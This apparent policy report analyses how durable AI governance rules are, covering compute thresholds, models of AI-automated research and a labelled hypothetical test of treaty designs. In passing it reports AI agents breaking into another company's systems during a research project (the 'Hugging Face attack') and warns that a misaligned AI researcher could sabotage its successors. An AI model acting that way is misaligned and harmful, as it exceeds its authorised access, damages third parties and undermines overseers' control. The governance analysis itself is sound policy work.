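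The United States signed the convention under Biden, and the database still listed it as a signatory 21 months after Trump revoked Biden's order. This is weak evidence that treaties last longer. Before ratification, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, so remaining one requires very little of the American government. A government that ratified the convention, faced real duties under it and then lost an election would provide a better test, but there is no such case yet.

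When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. Ten weeks later, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The delay doesn't necessarily conflict with the convention, but it shows how lawmakers could weaken a treaty by amending the domestic law that implements it, without leaving the treaty or getting the other parties' agreement.

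## What AI-automated research would do to slow-changing targets

People did most AI research while governments wrote, kept or repealed these rules. If AI systems took over most of the work of designing and training their successors, targets that have changed slowly so far might change quickly, or they might stay the same but no longer correspond to the risk. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that AI-accelerated progress could make governance frameworks obsolete within months of their introduction.

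### How AI could speed up its own development

A developer's chips can run a limited number of AI researchers at once. If those researchers find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation, the developer can run twice as many of them on the same chips, without building a factory or hiring more staff. The larger group can then look for the next improvement.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens to do research that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

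The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find. Models of the loop reduce the contest to one condition. If each doubling of all the research done so far yields more than one doubling of efficiency, progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If it yields less, progress fades. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software efficiency A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

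Ho and Whitfill's estimates of these values for three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the ninth would take about two weeks, and after 17 months progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and the ninth would take over a year.

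The estimates of r are weak. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who published papers, and computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so they may have credited better algorithms with gains that needed more chips.

Time also limits the loop. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that equations like this one allow AI to improve infinitely by a certain date, which nobody expects to happen. He shows that this result requires the generation time, the time each pass through the loop takes, to shrink toward zero. Long training runs now take three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model without repeating the whole run, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

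### Whether experiments need too many chips

The main objection to predictions of a software-driven acceleration is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use those chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made this argument precise. They combine research compute K and labor L into research effort F:

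F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily labor can replace compute. Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and the number of researchers grows a millionfold while compute stays fixed. With σ = 2, research effort would rise about 250,000-fold. With σ = 0.5, it would slightly less than double.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. When they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was about zero, so extra labor without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

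The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI instead used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu concede that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed.

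Those who think the loop could overcome a shortage of chips reply that researchers already predict the behavior of large models from much smaller ones. AI might improve those predictions, or choose experiments more carefully. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for frontier training and for experiments in the same proportion, so they don't answer the objection about chips by themselves. Some algorithms also help much more at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they have outgrown the available training compute.

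In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues against this on economic grounds. Companies and governments will want chips to run valuable models, which leaves fewer for research, and decisions made years earlier largely fix the chip supply. He admits that readers persuaded by the case for software-driven acceleration may not be convinced.

The dispute matters to rule-makers because it affects whether a limit on chips would also limit automated research. It would if experiments are the bottleneck, but if labor can replace experiments, progress could accelerate while every company stayed within its chip limit.

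### What companies have measured

The best-known figure on AI-automated research comes from Anthropic, which rated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and published only the totals. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

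Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before is more relevant, but it doesn't separate AI's contribution from the effects of more chips and staff.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurement, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had said in July that the share of its research compute running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how much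 the company values them, but it doesn't measure how much they discover.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that these figures measure parts of the loop, but none establishes how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up the next round of development.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that link and found that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index. To sustain the loop, each extra point would then have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the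 staff probably overestimated.

This result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. The same paper cites another estimate of tenfold a year. Using that figure with the paper's other assumptions would lower the requirement to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough.

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency has to improve quickly, or the fixed stock of chips can't supply enough AI labor. The share of research tasks that AI can do also has to grow quickly, or the people doing the rest will limit progress. The second requirement looks easier to meet. For the first, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

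Both requirements held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The inputs are too uncertain, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result also doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because they ask whether AI's present contribution is large enough, while Tadepalli asks where the loop would lead as AI took on more of the work.

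Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate research, so they are well informed but have a stake in the question. The group is careful about the limits of its evidence. Public evidence supports planning for an acceleration but does not show that one has begun.

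### Compute thresholds

Published estimates of efficiency gains mostly lie between threefold and tenfold a year. If the current gain is fourfold and AI doubled the speed of progress, the gain would rise to 4², or 16-fold a year. If AI tripled the speed, it would rise to 4³, or 64-fold. The table uses the earlier formula, in which the compute needed for a fixed ability takes ln 10 / ln g years to fall tenfold, where g is the yearly gain. The last column uses 20 months because the EU took that long to apply the duties after agreeing on its threshold.

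| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20 months | one tenth |
| 16-fold | 10 months | one hundredth |
| 60-fold | 7 months | about one 900th |

A threshold meant to catch a fixed ability would be useless before it took effect. Counting chips would also give governments less time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP in a little over four years. The same fall would take 20 months at a 16-fold yearly gain and less than 14 months at 60-fold. These rates couldn't continue indefinitely, because algorithms have physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

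Thresholds would also fail in a way that officials who watched only training compute would not notice. If efficiency improved while the stock of chips stayed the same, models would become much more capable, but the largest training runs would not grow. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP might rise no faster than before, and a frontier-connected threshold would hardly move.

### Factories and construction times

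A treaty on chip factories would fail differently. Inspectors could still visit the factories, but the AI research loop would run on chips that companies already owned, so the treaty would do much less to limit the risk. If experiments turned out to be the bottleneck, however, the supply of chips would become one of the best available controls on the pace of AI.

AI could also shorten construction. It already helps design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest it could speed up robotics enough to automate chip production. Leicht considers AI-driven growth in manufacturing possible in principle but says it would be hard and could take a while. Even if AI eliminated the time spent on permits and preparation, constructing a leading-edge chip factory would still take about three years until someone built machines that could do the work faster.

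Data centers are more exposed, since xAI needed only 122 days to fit out an existing building without automated research. But politics could slow construction even if technology sped it up. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Factories would therefore probably remain recognizable for years after an acceleration began. This is less useful than it sounds because, if AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, it would make as much progress during a three-year construction project as it would in 30 years at the present rate.

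### Companies

Acceleration might make the list of leading companies more stable. Ord argues that it would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, and a newcomer would struggle to catch up. A rule for large developers would still cover the right companies at first.

A rule whose duties begin at release would miss a system that a developer kept for its own research. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or don't specify what companies should measure. Leicht doubts that companies could stay out of the market for long, because they need to show results in return for investors' money. But if automated research were moving fast, a few months would be enough for several generations of models.

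Smaller developers would also become a problem sooner. Efficiency gains come from ideas, which employees can take to another company and researchers can publish. Once a method spread, many firms below any spending threshold could reproduce an ability that only the leading developer had until recently.

### Testing bodies, safety cases and risk lists

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test. At ten times the present pace, models would advance as much in those five months as they now do in more than four years, and the test would probably be too easy by the time it was ready. The institute could continue only if it found a much faster way to write tests. AI might help, although METR got no useful evaluations when it asked models to design them.

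Some tests would become outdated sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Biology depends more on slow real-world experiments. Hacking tests would therefore need replacing first, and testing bodies could plan their staffing around that.

Testers would also have to examine how companies made a model, because a misaligned AI researcher could sabotage its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that people who are less involved in the research may lose the expertise to notice such sabotage.

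A duty to produce a safety case has an advantage over the other rules here. If a company may not use a new model until reviewers have approved the case, the duty can't fall behind the technology. If each review took four weeks, no company could complete more than 13 reviewed generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. In Ord's terms, the review would set a minimum generation time. Each generation could still bring a larger improvement than the last, so the duty would slow an acceleration without necessarily stopping it.

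The drawback is that companies would lose more progress during each review. A company that lost as much progress as now takes years while waiting for approval would be tempted to describe a major change as a minor update. Its government might be tempted to help if it thought a rival state was not waiting.

The main risk categories would still apply, because faster progress would bring forward dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but the severity levels within them would not last long. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, which would be about three weeks at ten times the pace. Chan and colleagues also warn that whoever controlled the leading systems could escape the usual checks on power within and between states, a danger that the official lists mostly omit.

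### Regulating automated research itself

Governments could make automated research the target. Ord mentions monitoring, human control, monthly limits on capability gains, mandatory pauses, and bans on some methods. Chan and colleagues suggest regular reports to governments and auditors, isolated networks for certain systems, and ways to pause particular research at a data center.

The target "AI systems that help develop AI systems" should last, because the description will still fit as the systems become more capable. But it is too broad on its own. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, so a rule with this target would cover nearly everything a developer does unless a trigger narrowed it.

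That trigger could go out of date quickly. A rule that applied once AI led 10% of a company's research would not have covered Anthropic at the start of 2026 but would have by August. Once the share reached 100%, it could not register any further change. A limit on the number of chips running AI researchers would be easier to define, but the same number of chips would produce more research every month.

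Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI could focus on efficiency. In the model, no explosion occurs if each doubling of research yields at most one doubling of efficiency. Meeting that limit would require cutting the yield by about 6% at the central estimate and by 60% at the upper end of the interval. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so an inspector could not tell whether a company had complied. The limit would also hold back improvements that only made AI cheaper for customers.

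Reporting and pauses need less precision. A company could tell officials how it divided its research budget among staff, experiments and AI researchers without anyone agreeing on the exact rate of progress. Chan and colleagues want these arrangements in place before an intelligence explosion, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse the power to pause research by slowing every company except one it favored.

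States would find it hard to verify a pause in each other's research. Unless inspectors could see a company's records as well as count its chips, a state could agree to a pause and continue the research on chips it said were serving customers.

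## International rule designs tested against four model generations

Automated AI research is still largely a forecast, but the models that companies have built since 2023 have already changed enough to test different kinds of treaty. What follows is a constructed exercise. It imagines that the governments that met at Bletchley in November 2023 signed seven treaties there, and it follows each treaty through four model generations:

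1. GPT-4 and its rivals, until August 2024;
2. reasoning models, starting with o1 in September 2024;
3. the long-running agents of 2025, built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5;
4. the Mythos and Astra models of 2026.

In these imaginary treaties, unlike real ones, the United States and China both join, the rules take effect at once and everyone complies, so any failure comes from the design. Negotiators in 2023 might also have chosen worse designs, since some of those tested come from later proposals.

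### Two kinds of compute threshold

The first treaty makes developers report and test any model above a fixed compute threshold. Negotiators could have copied the 10^26 FLOP threshold from Biden's executive order, which was days old. That threshold would have covered no publicly known model until Grok 3 came out in February 2025.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, chosen a month later, would have covered GPT-4 from the start. But it would have missed DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By 2026, a treaty with the EU's threshold would have covered dozens of aging models but neither Kimi K2.5 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro. States would have needed to change the threshold by 2025, and there would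 have been good arguments for both raising and lowering it.

The second treaty sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. On Epoch's estimates, the threshold would have started at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra would soon have raised it to 5 × 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen just below that. A month later, Grok 3 would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been exempt.

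When GPT-5 came out that August, it would have exceeded the threshold by only a third, which is within the likely error of the estimates. A treaty designed to follow the frontier could therefore have missed a leading model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had at most a fifth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. States would not have needed to amend the formula, but they would have needed a second rule for abilities that stayed dangerous after the frontier had advanced.

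An online proposal from 2023 would have raised thresholds slightly every day on a published schedule and let a board of experts quickly vote to lower them when someone found a way to do more with less compute. Developers would also have had to count the compute behind any model that produced their training data, so the rules would have covered many distilled models.

The board would have faced its first hard decision with o1. By Ord's figures, using 100 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to using between 10 and 100 times as much training compute, so the experts could have justified lowering the threshold by a factor of 10 or a factor of 100.

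In July 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a register of models that also had a movable threshold. They chose its starting point because governments knew least about models of that size, and they did not claim that danger began there. A government that found a serious risk could suspend a model's registration, and businesses would then have to stop using the model. Suspension would have worked on commercial products in all four generations. It would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to deploy that model.

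### Companies, chips and buildings

The third treaty covers any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. Google and Microsoft would have met that test from the start, OpenAI and Anthropic later, as their budgets grew, and xAI probably in 2024. The arrival of reasoning models would not have changed which companies the treaty covered. DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably have stayed outside it throughout.

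The duties would have gone out of date before the definition of a large developer that triggers them. Negotiators in 2023 would probably have copied the companies' promise to the White House to test models before release. That promise was inadequate by the time of the Hugging Face attack, so states would have had to make the duties begin earlier, but they could have kept the definition.

The fourth treaty requires states to declare their AI chips and largest data centers. If it had used the cluster threshold in Biden's order, about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, it would have covered no known site in the first generation, only Colossus at the start of the second, and more than twenty sites in the fourth, which is still few enough to inspect.

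At the growth rate since 2022, a register of newly made chips would have covered about 97% of the world's AI computing power after three years. But inspectors could have found all of OpenAI's chips where they should be while OpenAI's agents were attacking another company.

Small undeclared sites are also hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, tracking new chips stays manageable if thresholds fall, but finding hidden ones does not. Satellites can usually identify data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

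At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a month. A site with 1,000 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about nine months. By the fourth generation, a state could therefore have trained a model close to GPT-5's level in a building that would probably go unnoticed in satellite images.

### Safety cases, bans and incident reports

The fifth treaty requires developers to write a safety case and have a recognized testing body examine it. The treaty must also define which developers are covered, and if it uses the same $1 billion trigger, it misses the same Chinese companies.

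In the first generation, a developer could have argued that its model was too weak to do much harm. Reasoning models would have required tests at high inference compute, and agents would have required evidence about monitoring and isolation, but the duty itself could have stayed the same. A duty that began only at release, however, would have needed amending by 2026.

The testing bodies would have been a weakness in the early years. Britain's institute was just opening in November 2023, and China might have had no suitable body to name.

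The sixth design, a ban defined by outcome, would have needed the least revision. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, ban superintelligence in the first article of their draft treaty. They define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition would have stayed relevant through all four generations, and presumably no model in the test would have met it.

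But nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft treats anyone who trains above its compute limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. The lasting ban therefore depends on limits that will go out of date.

States could instead set an acceptable probability of disaster. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US aviation authority requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which gives an industry view, says such figures are much harder to set for AI because there is little historical data and new systems may fail in unfamiliar ways. A narrower ban on AI break-ins would have applied to the Hugging Face attack if it covered accidents, but only after the damage was done.

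The seventh treaty obliges states to tell one another about serious AI incidents, whatever the size of the developer. Before 2026 they might have had little to report. A definition of "serious" that required death or injury, or that exempted testing, would have missed the Hugging Face attack. One that covered any unauthorized entry into someone else's computers would have included that attack and the three cases Anthropic found.

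*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives a separate reason to favor the fifth and seventh designs. It compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international cooperation on model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits for rules on who gets chips. Its criteria include cross-border harm and companies' ability to move to laxer countries, but not how long a rule would last.

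The table sets out the results. It uses 10^25 FLOP for the fixed threshold.

| Design | GPT-4 class | Reasoning models | Agents of 2025 | Mythos and Astra class | Main amendment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Covers GPT-4 and a few rivals | Misses DeepSeek-R1 | Covers GPT-5 and dozens of others | Misses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 | The number, by 2025 |
| Frontier-connected threshold | Covers GPT-4 and its rivals | Narrowly misses DeepSeek-R1 | Narrowly covers GPT-5 | Misses the same Chinese models by more | A second rule for older dangers |
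| Duties on large developers | Covers Google and Microsoft, then OpenAI and Anthropic | Adds xAI; probably misses DeepSeek | Same companies | Covers OpenAI and Anthropic; probably misses Moonshot | Duties that begin before release |
| Declared chips and sites | Covers new chips; no known site | Adds Colossus | Adds more large sites | Covers over 20 sites; misses what agents do | The size of a declared site |
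| Safety case and testing body | Covers large developers, with few competent testers | Same, with new evidence on inference | Same, with new evidence on containment | Misses internal tests if the duty begins at release | Duties that begin before release |
| Ban defined by outcome | Covers everyone; bans no known model | Same | Same | Same, unless it also bans break-ins | None, but it needs a measurable trigger |
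| Incident notification | Covers everyone; little to report | Same | Same | Covers the Hugging Face attack if tests count | The definition of an incident |

### Proxies that stop serving a law's purpose

A compute threshold is a proxy that lawmakers can measure in place of the danger they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines what happens when a proxy stops working and a rule no longer serves its purpose. The rule can cover too much, too little, or both. The article predicts that any compute threshold will soon cover both too much and too little, as the fixed threshold in the test did by 2026.

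States can also exploit a proxy. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". As the Institute for Law & AI recounts, the Soviet Union then built a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it never technically entered orbit. The two countries did not agree on better wording until 1979. Nvidia used a similar loophole by slowing the connections on one of its chips, but American officials could close it in a year because they did not need China's agreement.

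Proxies are still useful. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour sometimes punishes safe drivers and lets dangerous ones go, but the police can enforce it more consistently than an instruction to "drive safely". *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) advises lawmakers to use technical proxies sparingly and to regulate uses and effects instead. That works well for software that screens job applicants, but less well for a model that might be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

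*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests writing a law's purpose into its text so that courts can interpret the proxy sensibly. It also recommends regular reviews, though it concedes that agencies often treat these as a formality. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that regulators watch for signs that their measures are failing.

A statement of purpose would be less useful in a treaty between the United States and China than in an American statute. American courts can tell an agency what a statute is for, but neither government is likely to let a foreign or international court decide what its AI companies may train. The two states would need to agree on a way to change the proxy.

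### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own limits

Treaties often put general promises in the main text and technical details in annexes that are easier to change. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but accepted no limits on the chemicals damaging it. The limits came two years later in the Montreal Protocol (United Nations, 2018). At first, states only had to halve their use of the listed chemicals from 1986 levels (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*).

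The parties can tighten those limits without negotiating a new treaty. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* sets out how:

1. Experts assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years.
2. If a government proposes a new limit, the treaty's secretariat tells every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote, subject to a further condition that protects particular groups of states.
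4. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies the parties. It binds all of them, including any that voted against it, according to International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

No parliament has to ratify the change. In December 1995, for example, the parties lowered a figure in the limit on chemicals called HCFCs from 3.1 to 2.8, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The change took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists four meetings between 1990 and 1997 at which the parties used the procedure. The European Commission, by comparison, had not yet used its power to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

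Governments rarely agree to be outvoted, but this procedure limited their risk because it applies only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

The extra voting condition also protected the states with most at stake. At first, the two-thirds majority had to include countries that used at least half of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could block a change together. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment program, replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and all other countries, so neither group could impose a limit on the other. Developing countries also received more time and financial help to comply. Chemical companies, meanwhile, were finding substitutes to sell.

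An AI treaty could borrow the procedure for adjusting ozone limits, but it would be slow. A change would require six months' notice and take effect eight months later, for a total of 14 months, which is longer than a model generation usually lasts. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall 3.6-fold over those 14 months. Ozone limits also had to move in only one direction, while an AI threshold may have to rise or fall.

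The voting rules would be even harder to copy. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. If a majority had to represent half of that computing power, the United States could block any change by itself, but China could not. The later version would work better if the United States and China formed one of the two groups, because a majority of a two-member group requires both members, which would give each country a veto.

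The UN's scientific panel on AI could carry out the first step, but no AI treaty yet requires governments to consider changing a limit when the panel reports.

### Draft agreements with movable thresholds

Scher and colleagues openly give the United States and China these vetoes. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A technical body would propose changes, and its director-general could alter a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. That change would lapse after 30 days unless a council, initially made up of the two countries, approved it.

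This is far quicker than the Montreal procedure, and thirty days is less than the seven weeks a model typically stays in the lead. But an emergency change would last only a month if either government objected, so the arrangement depends on the two continuing to agree about the danger.

In the four-generation test, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have caught DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the other thresholds mostly missed. It would have caught them by banning almost every important new model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the limit is deliberately below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. People could keep using existing models and retrain them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

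Even this limit would weaken over time. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 could match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in November 2023, which is slightly more than GPT-4 used. The draft would try to prevent this by banning research into better training methods and allowing larger runs to use only approved techniques. Inspectors would then have to check what researchers were working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

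Small clusters are a further difficulty. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. MIRI calculates that these would take 730 days to reach 10^24 operations at full speed. At a more realistic 40%, they would need five years. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find somewhat larger clusters either. If efficiency tripled each year despite the research ban, then after two years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 81 days at full speed.

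*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips built to enforce an agreement. States would still allow small clusters of ordinary chips and would have to keep renegotiating their maximum size. Nothing would physically stop a country that made its own chips from ignoring a new limit.

Most drafts pay less attention to when the limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has succeeded. Finke recommends a five-year compute limit, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let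 it end.

This reverses the order of the ozone agreements, in which research came before limits. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for governments to wait. But all four generations in the test would have fitted inside the five-year term, so the initial limit would still need some way to change before the organization finished its work.

### The price of a rule that lasts

The designs that needed the least amendment in the test are also among the hardest to verify. For example, an inspector would need technical judgment and access to secrets to decide whether a safety case is good enough, and an expert from a rival state might reach the opposite conclusion in good faith.

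Finke finds the same tension between accuracy and ease of verification in rules for ending a treaty. A fixed date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, while progress in safety research is a better guide but harder to verify. Finke gives accuracy more weight because the paper assumes the governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would probably prefer a rule they could check.

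Letting a technical body update the numbers seems to offer both, but the updates would have commercial effects. A lower compute threshold would mainly burden American companies with the largest training runs, as long as it stayed above what Chinese developers typically use. If the body lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the rule would also cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. Each government would have reason to suspect that the other's experts had chosen a number to suit their own industry.

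Negotiators could reduce that suspicion by agreeing in advance on limits to the body's authority. They might let it lower a threshold by up to a factor of three each year and require both governments to approve any larger cut. If efficiency improved 5.3-fold a year, the upper end of the published estimates, the threshold would still be more than five times too high after three years of threefold cuts.

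A right to leave would make delegation easier to accept, since no state would be bound indefinitely by numbers it opposed. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest large data center took about that long to build and the remaining members would need time to respond. That is enough warning if the departing state has yet to build a large data center, but a state that already had 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP within three days of the notice period ending.
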